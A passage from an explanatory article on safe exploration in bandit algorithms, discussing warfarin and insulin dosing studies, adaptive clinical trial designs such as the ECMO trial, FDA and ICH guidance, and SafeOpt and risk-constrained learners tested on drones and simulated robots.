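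The LASSO Bandit is much faster but experiments more crudely, giving each dose to some patients on a fixed schedule, whatever their charts show. The proof limits these forced choices to $6Kq\log T$, where $K$ is the number of doses, $T$ is the number of patients and $q$ is a constant that the designer sets. With three doses and $q=1$, the value Bastani and Bayati used in their tests on artificial data, the limit is 153 among the first 5,000 patients, and as many as 95 could fall among the first 200. They write that such pure exploration may be "prohibitively costly or unethical" in medicine, and suggest rules that explore only within a confidence set or avoid exploring.

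Clinicians who discussed the work with them had a different worry. The medium dose is never more than one step away from the correct one, but a learner can give a low dose to somebody who needs a high one, or the reverse. Bastani and Bayati therefore tabulated the learner's choices after 5,000 patients:

| Correct dose | Share of patients | Given low | Given medium | Given high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
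| Low | 33% | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Medium | 54% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| High | 13% | 3% | 90% | 7% |

Of every 1,000 patients, about 645 get the correct dose, compared with 540 under the doctors' rule, and about seven get a dose two steps off. The net gain of 105 arises because about 197 patients get the correct dose where the doctors' rule would have given them the wrong one, while 92 patients for whom the medium dose was right now get a different dose.

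The doctors' rule gives the wrong starting dose to the 46% of patients who need a low or high one, and this error rate does not fall as the clinic treats more patients. Nearly all of the learner's gains go to patients who need a low dose. Of the 130 patients in every 1,000 who need a high dose, the learner gives it to only nine. It gives another four the low dose, which leaves them worse off than the doctors' rule would.

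Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse a two-step error is than a one-step error, but the 0 or −1 reward scores all wrong doses the same. On the figures above, the doctors' rule would come out ahead only if a two-step error were more than about 16 times as bad as a one-step error. That margin seems fairly comfortable, but it applies to a learner that has already seen 5,000 patients. Two-step errors were probably more common among the first 200, when the learner knew little and forced choices were most frequent.

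The simulation also simplifies the problem, sometimes to the learner's disadvantage. Bastani and Bayati point out that warfarin dosing is not a true bandit problem, because a doctor who starts with the wrong dose finds the right one within weeks. A learner in a clinic would then be told the right dose, but the researchers withheld it from the simulated learner. However, the simulated learner found out immediately whether each dose was right, whereas in a clinic many new patients would arrive before the result was known. The simulation counts wrong starting doses rather than strokes and bleeds, some of which a doctor would prevent by adjusting the dose.

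### Insulin before meals

Insulin has a narrower margin for error. In *ESCADA*, Demirel, Celik and Tekin simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. Before each meal, the learner recommends a dose meant to bring blood glucose close to 112.5 mg/dl. A level below 70 mg/dl is hypoglycaemia, which can be life-threatening. Each patient had 30 different meals and received 15 recommendations for each meal.

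| Method | Share of doses that led to hypoglycaemia |
|---|---|
| Standard optimistic learner, under three definitions of reward | 26%, 29% and 6.5% |
| Ordinary dose calculator | 6.1% |
| Dose calculator tuned to each patient | 0.2% |
| ESCADA without its safety limit | 0.10% |
| ESCADA | 0.05% |

A learner that made one dose in four dangerous would be unusable. But most of the problem seems to come from the reward, because removing ESCADA's safety limit only raised its rate of dangerous doses from 0.05% to 0.10%. A standard optimistic learner looks for the largest outcome, whereas insulin dosing has a blood sugar target that a patient can end up above or below. ESCADA aims at that target directly. To run the standard learner, Demirel and colleagues had to convert closeness to the target into a score, and the learner's safety depended heavily on which formula they chose.

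The safety limit mattered more when each patient ate the same meal every time, because the algorithm could not learn from other meals. Hypoglycaemia then followed 1.75% of doses without the limit and 0.31% with it. Like other dose-limiting algorithms, ESCADA needs some safe doses to start from, and Demirel and colleagues took these from the calculator. The rate fell to 0.07% when they used the tuned calculator, which almost always supplied safe doses.

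### Why trials rarely use bandit rules

Bandit theorists have used clinical trials as their standard example since Thompson's 1933 paper, but for most of that time the example was hypothetical. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, wrote that no trial had yet applied the theory. They quote the statistician Peter Armitage, who concluded in 1985 that the theoreticians had the wrong problem, the people who ran trials had neglected the theory, or both.

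Villar and colleagues' own simulations show why both sides were partly right. A conventional trial uses fixed randomisation, which means that a patient's chance of getting each treatment stays the same throughout the trial. Statisticians choose the number of patients to give the trial enough power, which is the probability that the final test detects a real difference. Villar and colleagues considered two treatments with success rates of 30% and 50%, for which fixed randomisation with 148 patients has a power of about 0.8. They then simulated 10,000 such trials under each of several rules for assigning treatments.

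One of the rules is the Gittins index, which exactly solves a version of the bandit problem in which later patients count slightly less than earlier ones. It gives each treatment a score that combines its results so far with the value of learning more about it, and the next patient gets the treatment with the highest score. In Villar and colleagues' table, an untested treatment scores 0.870 and one that has worked for three of four patients scores 0.853, so the next patient gets the untested one.

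| Rule | Average successes among 148 patients | Share of patients on the better treatment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed randomisation | 59.2 | 50% | 0.81 |
| Thompson sampling | 64.9 | 69% | 0.80 |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.0 | 72% | 0.80 |
| Greedy choice | 67.8 | 78% | 0.23 |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 86% | 0.36 |

If every patient got the better treatment, an average of 74 would be treated successfully. The Gittins index comes within four of that and produces 11 more successes than fixed randomisation. But nearly two thirds of trials using it would fail to establish that the better treatment works.

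Much of this loss comes from the unequal groups. Under the Gittins index, an average of 129 patients get the better treatment and 19 the worse one. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates depends mostly on the smaller group, and is about 0.114, compared with 0.079 for two groups of 74. This larger error alone would reduce the power to roughly 0.54. The rest of the loss has other causes, including the correlation between one patient's result and the next patient's treatment.

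The Gittins index also distorts the estimates because, like a greedy learner, it can drop a treatment after a run of bad luck and leave its estimated success rate too low. In the simulation, the treatment with a true success rate of 30% averaged 23%, while the better one averaged almost exactly 50%. A trial would therefore overstate the better treatment's advantage by about a third. Greedy choice got stuck on the worse treatment in 17% of the simulated trials, compared with 0.35% for the Gittins index.

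Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound rule lost almost no statistical power, because they keep giving both treatments to some patients. This exploration is a concern in a hospital, but a trial needs it to reach a conclusion. When the two treatments were equally good, the trial wrongly declared the new one better 6.6% of the time under Thompson sampling, above the intended rate of about 5%.

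Villar and colleagues found a way to keep most of the benefit in trials with several new treatments and a control, which is usually the standard treatment. They reserved one patient in four for the control and used the Gittins index to divide the rest among three new treatments. With 423 patients, this design had a power of 0.93 and 182 successes, compared with 0.81 and 148 for fixed randomisation.

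Even a well-designed rule needs each patient's outcome before the next patient arrives, which is realistic for a quick test result but not for five-year survival. If the rule has no randomness, an unscrupulous sponsor could also predict the next treatment and choose whom to enrol accordingly.

Changes in the kind of patient who enrols can also bias the comparison between treatments. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and 40% of the first 50 patients recover and 60% of the next 50, because the later ones are less ill. If the first 50 are split evenly and 45 of the next 50 get treatment A because it took an early lead by chance, we would expect 53% of the patients on A to recover and 43% of those on B. This gap could be mistaken for solid evidence that A is better.

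### The ECMO trial

The most famous trial to use an adaptive rule of this kind had twelve patients, all newborn babies with severe respiratory failure. Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published it in 1985. They compared conventional treatment with ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), in which a machine outside the body takes over the work of the lungs. They expected most babies on conventional treatment to die, so they chose a rule that would move away from a failing treatment quickly.

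The rule, a randomised form of "play the winner", works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctors draw a ball for each baby and put it back. If the baby survives, they add another ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment. The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and each further survivor on ECMO raised the odds of drawing ECMO again. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived.

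The design protected patients well, since eleven of the twelve babies got the treatment that later proved superior. But the evidence it produced was weak, because the comparison group was a single baby, who may have been sicker than the others. Even if the two treatments were equally good, there was a one in twelve chance, or about 8%, that the one baby who died would be the one treated conventionally, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Other critics held that the earlier evidence for ECMO was already so strong that no baby should have had conventional treatment.

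The result did not settle the question, and doctors went on to randomise more babies. In a Boston trial published in 1989, four of ten babies on conventional treatment died and none of nine on ECMO. Most people were finally convinced by a British trial of 185 babies, published in 1996, in which 54 of 92 babies died in the conventional group and 30 of 93 in the ECMO group. If the conventional group had died at the ECMO group's rate, about 24 more babies would have lived. Some of these later trials might have happened whatever the Michigan doctors had done, but a rule that protects patients in one trial can shift harm to patients in the next.

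### The dispute over adaptive allocation

The usual justification for assigning treatments at random is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, accepts that equipoise may exist at the start of a trial but argues that it diminishes as results come in. Researchers who run conventional trials avoid the problem by not looking at the results. Berry, a statistician who has promoted adaptive trials since the 1970s and is affiliated with a consulting firm named after him, calls this self-blinding unethical.

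Berry argues that a patient in a trial matters as much as one who falls ill afterwards. The Belmont Report, the standard American statement of research ethics, separates research, which aims at general knowledge, from medical practice, which aims to help a particular person. Berry considers this distinction outdated. He illustrates the gain from adaptation with two treatments whose success rates are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Fixed randomisation succeeds for half of the patients on average. With 100 patients, the best bandit strategy succeeds for 65%, close to the 67% that perfect knowledge would allow.

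Most trials would probably produce a smaller gain than this. Under Berry's assumption, the success rates of the two treatments differ by about 33 percentage points on average, and few real treatments differ that much. In the trial of 148 patients, where the difference was 20 percentage points, the Gittins index raised the success rate from 40% to 47%.

Defenders of fixed randomisation can also reply that early results can mislead. With true success rates of 30% and 50% and ten patients on each treatment, the worse treatment is ahead about one time in eight, so a doctor who acts on every early lead will sometimes move patients to the worse treatment. The objections about power, bias and changing patient populations also apply. Berry concedes that his early critics were right to call him naive about how trials work, and says he had to become an expert in conventional trials before he could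 change them.

However, *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* points out that fixed randomisation gives a large number of trial patients the inferior treatment. When the disease is rare, those patients may be a substantial share of everyone who has it, and few others are left to benefit from the trial's findings.

The answer to this dispute seems to depend largely on the number of future patients. A rough calculation from the figures in Villar and colleagues assumes that doctors adopt the better treatment only if the trial detects the difference. Using the Gittins index instead of fixed randomisation gains 11 successes inside the trial but lowers the probability of detection by 0.445. Each missed detection means 0.2 fewer successes per future patient, so the average loss is 0.089 successes per future patient. The Gittins index is therefore the better choice only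 if fewer than about 125 people will need the treatment later. Thompson sampling gains about six successes and loses very little power, so by the same calculation it is the better choice for up to about 2,000 future patients.

Berry reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two diseases. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 Americans a year, and he grants that a large conventional trial may be close to the best design for studying it. Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder, affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States. For Tay-Sachs, he would give each new therapy to every available patient until the death rate showed that it was no better than existing care.

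Clinical trials have made somewhat more use of ideas from bandit problems since 2015. Berry counts scores of trials whose designs draw on these ideas and describes fifteen of them, although he says that Bayesian trials are still a small minority. Most of the change is in designs that adjust patients' odds of receiving each treatment under human supervision, which leaves far less to the algorithm than an unrestricted learner would.

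### What regulators accept

The FDA's guidance on adaptive designs, issued in late 2019, allows trials to shift patients towards the treatment that is doing better, provided that the investigators plan the shift in advance and the final analysis accounts for it. An earlier FDA draft defined an adaptive design as a "prospectively planned opportunity for modification" of some part of a study. A bandit algorithm can meet that definition because its designers write down the updating rule before the first patient arrives. But the guidance is for trials, which end with an analysis, and does not cover a dosing system that keeps learning on a hospital's patients for years.

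An international version is still in preparation. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, endorsed a draft guideline called E20 on 25 June 2025, five and a half years after the FDA's guidance (ICH, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, 2025). The FDA published the draft for comment in September 2025, labelled "Not for implementation" (*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, 2025).

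Drug companies mostly welcomed the draft but objected that it would require more justification for an adaptive design than for a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The European Medicines Agency collected such comments for the ICH's expert group in its *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline*. In June 2026, the ICH's assembly adopted one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*). E20 remained a draft. The assembly scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026.

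### Learners that already run on people

Contextual bandits do choose which messages health apps send to large numbers of people. The largest test so far is PEARL, a trial that Google ran with users of its Fitbit activity trackers. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*) enrolled 13,463 American adults who walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day and randomly divided them into four groups. One group got no messages. The other three got one message a day for 60 days, chosen at random in one group, by fixed rules based on a survey in another, and by a contextual bandit in the third.

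The bandit had twelve actions, each pairing one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, with morning or afternoon delivery. Its context included age, weight, survey answers and recent walking. The reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours compared with the person's usual level. The learner followed the epsilon-greedy rule and used a model to predict each action's reward. The researchers retrained the model every week on pooled data from everyone in the group.

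| Extra daily steps in the bandit group, compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Survey-based messages | 238 | 135 |

In the second month, the bandit's advantages over random messages and over survey-based messages were not statistically significant (adjusted P values of 0.19 and 0.20). The researchers had named these in advance as the primary comparisons. The comparison with no messages was significant, but it was not a primary one. A gain of 210 steps is also under 4% of the starting level of about 5,600. The analysis covers only 7,711 people, because many others withdrew, did not meet the entry conditions or did not wear the device enough. PEARL is therefore good evidence that a bandit can run on thousands of people, but weak evidence that it chooses better messages than random selection does.

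This kind of exploration is tolerable, as the group with random messages shows most clearly. About 3,300 people received only random messages for two months as an ordinary part of an approved study. If doctors chose starting doses of warfarin at random, two thirds of patients would get the wrong dose, and about 15% would get one that was two steps off.

Lee and colleagues limited the possible harm before the learner made any choice. Behavioural scientists wrote or checked all of the roughly 155 messages, so even the worst choice was a message that an expert had judged acceptable. Participants gave informed consent and could dismiss a message or turn notifications off, and an ethics board reviewed the study. Some messages were still unsuitable, for instance because they assumed that a person had pavements or stairs nearby, and the consequence was a thumbs-down from the participant.

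None of this protection came from the learning algorithm, whose reward contained only steps. If a message had led somebody with a bad knee to walk too far, the extra steps would have counted as a success. Lee and colleagues note, in discussing the fading effect, that the reward covered only the next 24 hours, so the algorithm was not rewarded for choosing messages that would keep people active for longer.

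In the pilot study *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, Hotta, Kytö and colleagues (2026) built a bandit that recommends how much carbohydrate to eat at a meal and how long to walk afterwards, to limit the rise in blood glucose. Its 60 possible actions combine 10 to 100 g of carbohydrate with 5 to 30 minutes of walking. The participants were six healthy researchers at two Finnish universities, who wore glucose monitors.

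For the first six days, the app gave preset advice within a moderate range. The researchers then updated the model once for each person, and the app gave personalised advice for three days. The glucose response was 23% better on average in the second period. The study had only six people and no separate control group, and everyone had the two periods in the same order, so part of the improvement could have come from practice with the app.

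In the simulation, the learner did best with almost no random exploration because it started with each user's answers about eating and walking habits and a rough model of how glucose responds to meals. Without that information, a learner that explored little did markedly worse. However, the virtual users followed the same equations that the learner assumed, so real people would probably be harder to predict.

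The participants could ignore any recommendation and withdraw if they felt unwell. A poor recommendation meant, at worst, an unsatisfying dinner and an unnecessary walk. Hotta and colleagues say the method needs longer tests in people with diabetes. The same kind of advice would be risky for some of them, because someone who has injected insulin for a normal meal, then eats very little carbohydrate and goes for a walk, can develop hypoglycaemia.

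## Exploration on robots and other machines

A robot problem is a contextual bandit if the robot makes one choice, sees the outcome and then starts again from conditions that the choice did not affect. Choosing a grasp fits, with a camera image of the object as the context and a successful lift as the reward. So does a feeding robot's choice of how to pick up a piece of food. Choosing controller gains, the numbers that determine how strongly a machine corrects its errors, also fits if the gains stay fixed for a whole test. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) describe another case, a supervisor that picks a ready-made controller based on a drone's payload or a weather forecast and lets it run for a whole episode.

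Walking, driving and navigation don't fit the contextual bandit model, because each action changes the next state. A robot that turns left at a junction meets different obstacles from one that turns right. The usual model for these problems is a Markov decision process, in which every action produces a new state as well as a reward.

### Trap states

A trap state is one that the robot cannot leave without outside help, such as lying at the bottom of a flight of stairs or upside down in a field. The bad side of the Heaven or Hell problem is a trap state. A robot that enters one also loses everything it could have done afterwards.

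A bandit model cannot represent this damage, because every round starts afresh. Suppose a delivery robot would earn a reward of 1 for each of 1,000 deliveries, and on its tenth trip it tries a shortcut down some steps and breaks. In the model, it loses 1 and sets off on its eleventh trip, but in reality it loses 991 unless someone repairs it. The model is accurate only if someone reliably repairs the robot and returns it to the start.

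Some methods for Markov decision processes limit the robot to policies that let it recover from any state it visits. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) note in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that such a policy may not exist, and that the algorithms are far more complex and have no convergence guarantees. They chose the bandit model because it allows simpler algorithms with stronger guarantees. That choice is reasonable for tuning a laboratory machine that someone can reset after each test, but much less so for a vehicle in traffic.

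### Few trials, and some that cannot go wrong

Even when every test starts afresh, one bad test can end the experiment by destroying the hardware. A falling drone can also injure a bystander. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that even successful tests take time and wear out the machine.

Robots therefore get far fewer trials than regret bounds require. In a 2015 test, a drone learned from 30 flights of five seconds each. The table compares this with the earlier worked example of the bound for optimistic learners.

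| Milestone | Number of rounds | Flying time at five seconds per round |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's complete training | 30 | 2.5 minutes |
| Bound begins to exclude the worst possible learner, two features | 2,400 | 3.3 hours |
| The same, ten features | 44,300 | 62 hours |
| Permitted average loss falls below 0.05, ten features | over 50 million | nearly 8 years |

The flying times leave out battery changes and resets. A warehouse arm that makes ten picks a minute would reach 44,300 rounds in about three days. Since a failed pick usually means only a dropped parcel, a standard bandit learner may be acceptable there. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) makes a similar distinction between crashes that destroy a robot and crashes that only waste a run. A few harmless crashes may be worth accepting, because bolder exploration can find better settings.

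### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, has been the most influential method for machines that must never crash. They argued that optimistic learners accept low immediate rewards to explore, which makes them "unsuitable for safety-critical applications". Su and colleagues reported nearly the same claim ten years later.

SafeOpt looks for the best setting of a machine while keeping the expected performance of every tested setting above a limit $h$. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that gives each setting a predicted performance $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. The algorithm works as follows:

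1. The designer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. After each test, the algorithm updates the Gaussian process and calculates a lower bound on performance, $\ell_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, where $\beta_t$ sets the level of caution.
3. It adds a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. Here $d$ is the distance between the two settings, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which performance can change.
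4. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might be the best and those whose test might enlarge the set, and it tests the most uncertain of them all.

Suppose the limit is 0.60, the known safe gain is 0.40, and a change of 0.1 in the gain can change performance by at most 0.2. Once the lower bound at 0.40 reaches 0.80, every gain from 0.30 to 0.50 counts as safe. If a test at 0.50 then gives a lower bound of 0.90, the safe set extends to 0.65. If the lower bound at 0.65 is only 0.64, the set extends by only 0.02 more. As performance nears the limit, the steps shrink towards zero.

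SafeOpt never crosses a range of unsafe settings to reach safe ones beyond it. If performance falls below the limit at a gain of 0.70 and peaks at 0.90, SafeOpt starting from a lower gain won't find the peak. Sui and colleagues therefore compare it with the best setting reachable through safe steps, not the best overall.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every tested setting is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach. The safety guarantee holds from the first test, but it only constrains expected performance in each round, so a gust of wind could still bring down a drone with safe controller gains.

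### The quadrotor tests

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor Parrot drone. The algorithm tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and its speed. In each flight the drone had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which would certainly cause a crash. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly, and the researchers set the minimum acceptable performance slightly below that level.

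After 30 flights the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight had fallen below the limit. The first three tests stayed close to the starting gains. Later tests spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last stage concentrated on the most promising area.

The researchers did not test ordinary Bayesian optimization on the drone. They report that this method, which picks the setting with the highest upper bound, would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the Gaussian process was most uncertain. Those gains make the drone unstable. Like the learners in Liaw and Plaut's theorem about committing in the first round, the method acts before it has any evidence about the risk. But the comparison slightly favors SafeOpt, since an engineer would normally exclude gains known to cause crashes, as Berkenkamp and colleagues say.

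A drone did crash in a later series of tests with SafeOpt. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned a more sophisticated controller and scored each flight by how closely the drone followed its target. They first defined safety through that score alone. Quick, aggressive settings scored well, so the algorithm classified them as safe, but these settings also amplified measurement noise. The researchers stopped the run after the first serious crash.

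They then added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation speed, because fast rotation was a sign of dangerous oscillation. With this limit, the algorithm stopped before it reached the unsafe settings and improved performance by increasing the damping instead. The confidence bounds had not caused the earlier crash. The algorithm had kept the drone above its original limit, but that limit did not rule out dangerous oscillation.

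A contextual version treated flying speed as the context. The drone first learned to fly a circle of one metre radius at 1 m/s. The algorithm then used what it had learned to find safe settings at higher speeds, up to 1.8 m/s. The best settings were aggressive at low speeds and gentler at 1.8 m/s. The safety guarantee requires at least one known safe setting for every context that arrives. The researchers met this requirement by always choosing the highest speed for which the algorithm already knew a safe setting. Outside a laboratory, the context might be something they cannot control, such as the wind, and it may change before the algorithm knows a safe setting for the new conditions.

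### Doubts about the guarantee

The quadrotor tests did not use the confidence bounds from the theorem. Sui and colleagues prove safety for

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the performance function can be and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ tests can reveal about it. At the thirtieth test, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t = 1$, the lower bound lies about 280 standard deviations below the prediction. With bounds that wide, the algorithm would hardly ever add a setting to the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues used two standard deviations, and later robot studies used two, three or four.

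Fiedler and colleagues object that such choices remove the guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports a test on 100 artificial functions, with 10,000 noisy datasets for each. When the range was set at two standard deviations, the true function went outside it in about 2,700 of the 10,000 datasets on average. The figure varied greatly between functions, and a designer doesn't know in advance which kind of function a machine has. However, leaving the range does not always lead to an unsafe test.

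Newer bounds are much tighter, so their width is no longer the main obstacle. But they still need a value for $B$, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently cannot derive one from what they know about a machine. In their experiments, setting $B$ too low led to significant safety violations.

Fiedler and colleagues replace $B$ with quantities that engineers can interpret, the rate limit $L$ and a maximum size for the measurement noise. In the example above, if a test at 0.40 measures 0.80 and the noise is never more than 0.05, the true performance there is at least 0.75 and every gain within 0.075 of 0.40 is safe. The Gaussian process then only helps to choose among safe settings, so a poor model slows learning but does not cause a crash. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates $B$ from data. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) develop the same idea in *Safe exploration in reproducing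 kernel Hilbert spaces*, prove that the resulting algorithm is safe with a stated probability, and test it on simulators and a real inverted pendulum. However, the data for the estimate must come from tests on the machine, and those tests must already be safe.

Some recent work allows a limited rate of violations instead of trying to avoid them all. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) lets the user set an acceptable rate, such as 1%, and defines a violation as doing worse than an existing policy by more than a chosen margin. The algorithm becomes more cautious when violations exceed the permitted rate. At a rate of 1%, its formula allows no violations unless the run lasts more than 100 tests, over three times as many as the drone had. The method is therefore better suited to processes that can tolerate an occasional failed batch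 than to aircraft.

### Risk limits in contextual bandits

SafeOpt suits tuning a few settings, but its search becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. Other researchers have added risk limits to standard contextual bandit learners, which choose from a fixed list of actions.

*Safety-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandit* (Sun, Dey and Kapoor, 2017) adapts EXP4, a learner that keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies and draws its action from their weighted advice. In the adapted version, EXP4.R, each action has a cost and a risk. After every round, the learner lowers each policy's weight according to the policy's estimated cost plus $\lambda$ times its estimated risk. The factor $\lambda$ rises when the learner exceeds the risk limit and falls when it stays below. Because $\lambda$ starts at zero, risk doesn't affect the weights until the learner has exceeded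 the limit.

The theory allows any sequence of contexts, including positions that depend on the robot's last move, but regret compares policies only on the positions the robot actually visited. In navigation, regret therefore does not account for trap states or reflect the benefit of a policy that would have kept the robot out of a dead end.

Sun and colleagues tested EXP4.R on a simulated robot in an area of nine cells, some with a risk of 1 and others with none. Each of the 262,144 candidate policies assigned one of four directions to every cell. The average risk settled at the chosen limit while the cost kept falling, more slowly when the limit was stricter. Plain EXP4 cut costs faster, but its routes went straight through the high-risk cell in the middle. The simulation put the robot back at the start whenever it reached the goal or strayed too far, and the researchers left tests on real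 robots to future work.

The limit applies to the average over the whole run. If risk means the probability of a collision at each step, a limit of 0.1 allows one collision every ten steps. The guarantee also takes effect slowly, because the average excess over the limit shrinks only like $(K \ln N/T)^{1/4}$ for $K$ actions and $N$ policies. With the simulation's numbers, and ignoring the constant factor, this expression is 0.27 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after about eight million.

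Such prices, like limits on total cost, let a learner underspend in early rounds and overspend later. Pandit and colleagues address this weakness with constrained SquareCB, an algorithm that sets the price afresh in each round from its current estimates instead of past totals. The price is zero if the estimated cost is within the budget, and otherwise just high enough to bring that cost down to the budget.

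Suppose a fast controller has an estimated loss of 0.2 and a safety cost of 0.5, a slow one has a loss of 0.4 and a safety cost of 0.1, and the budget is 0.3. If the learner scores each controller by its loss plus 0.5 times its safety cost, both score 0.45. The learner picks each with probability one half, for an expected safety cost of 0.3. This meets the budget on average, but in half of the episodes the robot runs the fast controller, which exceeds it.

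They ran two simulated tests against two methods that set the price from past totals:

- **Drone.** The learner chose among six controllers to bring a drone to a height of one metre, with 600 combinations of starting state and payload. The cost was how far the drone overshot the target, with an average budget of 1.75 cm. After 200,000 episodes, regret was 57, compared with 94 and 88 for the other methods. The new algorithm settled within 1,000 episodes, and the others took about 10,000.
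- **Building.** The learner saw the weather forecast and chose among eight thermostat schedules to save energy while limiting discomfort. The run lasted 50,000 simulated days, or 137 years. In one set of runs, discomfort took about 2,500 days, nearly seven years, to settle close to the budget.

The new algorithm's total overshoot of the budget was six to nine times lower than that of the other methods. However, the drone test was mild, since ignoring the budget altogether gave an average overshoot of only about 2 cm. The main version also limits cost only on average over the different starting states, so it can exceed the budget for a heavy payload and make up for it with a light one. A stricter version applies the budget to each context separately, but it needs a fallback that is safe in every context. The researchers also chose the algorithm's exploration setting through extra simulated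 runs, which few owners of a real drone could do.

### Exploring in simulation

One way to avoid unsafe exploration on a real robot is to do all of it in simulation and then give the robot the finished controller. A simulated drone can crash 200,000 times at almost no cost, but this approach requires an accurate simulator. Berkenkamp and colleagues did not have one, because they knew neither the time delays in their drone nor how the manufacturer's on-board controller worked.

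Small simulator errors matter most near the edge of stability. A machine that corrects its position at a speed of $k$ times its error, after a delay of $\tau$ seconds, is stable only if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$. In a simulator with a delay of 0.10 seconds, every gain $k$ up to 15.7 would appear stable, but if the real delay is 0.15 seconds, any gain above 10.5 makes the machine's swings keep growing. More simulated episodes don't help, because they make the learner more certain about the simulator without providing any information about the real delay. Engineers often vary quantities such as delay and mass during simulated training, but this protects against errors only within the range they chose.

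Simulation also hides trap states if the program resets the robot after every failure and the reward doesn't account for what the failure would have stopped the robot from doing.

Simulation is more dependable as a source of starting information for careful tests on the real machine. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using it to find the first safe setting, which may perform badly. They also suggest that an inaccurate model could supply the Gaussian process's initial predictions, with the remaining uncertainty covering the model's errors. Fiedler and colleagues mention detailed simulations as a source for the rate limit $L$, but an error in $L$ is still dangerous. In the SafeOpt example, if performance can change twice as fast as in the simulator, a gain that counts as safe could have a true performance of 0.40, below the limit of 0.60.

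## Limiting exploration with a trusted policy or a cost limit

Most hospitals and companies that might use a learner already have a policy for making the same decisions, such as standard care or an existing ranking system. A designer can let the learner depart from that policy only as far as its running total of reward allows, or can set a cost that no action may exceed, much as SafeOpt sets a minimum performance for machines. Researchers have proved that learners can stay within such limits, usually without changing the $\sqrt{T}$ growth of regret. But the proofs assume that the designer knows something about safety before the first round, and the growth rate doesn't show all the regret that the limits add.

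### Exploring on credit from standard care

CLUCB (conservative linear upper confidence bound) is the algorithm that Kazerouni and colleagues designed for the cumulative baseline constraint. It goes through three steps in each round:

1. It finds the optimistic action, as an ordinary optimistic learner would.
2. It calculates the lowest total reward it could have at the end of the round if it took that action. This is the baseline's known reward for every round in which it followed the baseline, plus the lowest value that any model in the confidence set gives to all its optimistic choices together, including the new one.
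3. It takes the optimistic action if this total is at least $1-\alpha$ times what the baseline would have earned by then. Otherwise it follows the baseline for this round.

Suppose standard care has an expected benefit of 0.60 per patient, the hospital tolerates a 10% loss, and a new treatment might have no benefit. The learner must then keep the average expected benefit at or above 0.54 per patient. In round 9, the first eight patients, all on standard care, contribute 4.8. Nine patients require 4.86, so the ninth also gets standard care. In round 10, the first nine patients contribute 5.4, exactly what ten patients require, so the learner can give the tenth the new treatment. If that one result is not enough to raise the new treatment's worst-case benefit above zero, the learner can next try it in round 20.

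The rest of the run depends on how good the treatment is. Suppose its range is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ patients, as in the three-dose example, and every outcome equals the average. If the true benefit is 0.80, the third patient to get the treatment does so in round 26, and the results are then good enough that everybody afterwards gets it too. If the treatment is worthless, the learner gives it to patients 10, 20 and 30, and then drops it because its ceiling has fallen to 0.58. An ordinary optimistic learner would also give it to three patients, but they would be the first three, so the constraint in this example delays the harm without reducing it.

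Kazerouni and colleagues designed CLUCB with a company manager in mind who will switch the algorithm off if its losses pass some threshold. CLUCB works well for that problem because it keeps the algorithm running long enough to become useful. But it limits only the total loss, so it can still choose a harmful treatment for an individual patient.

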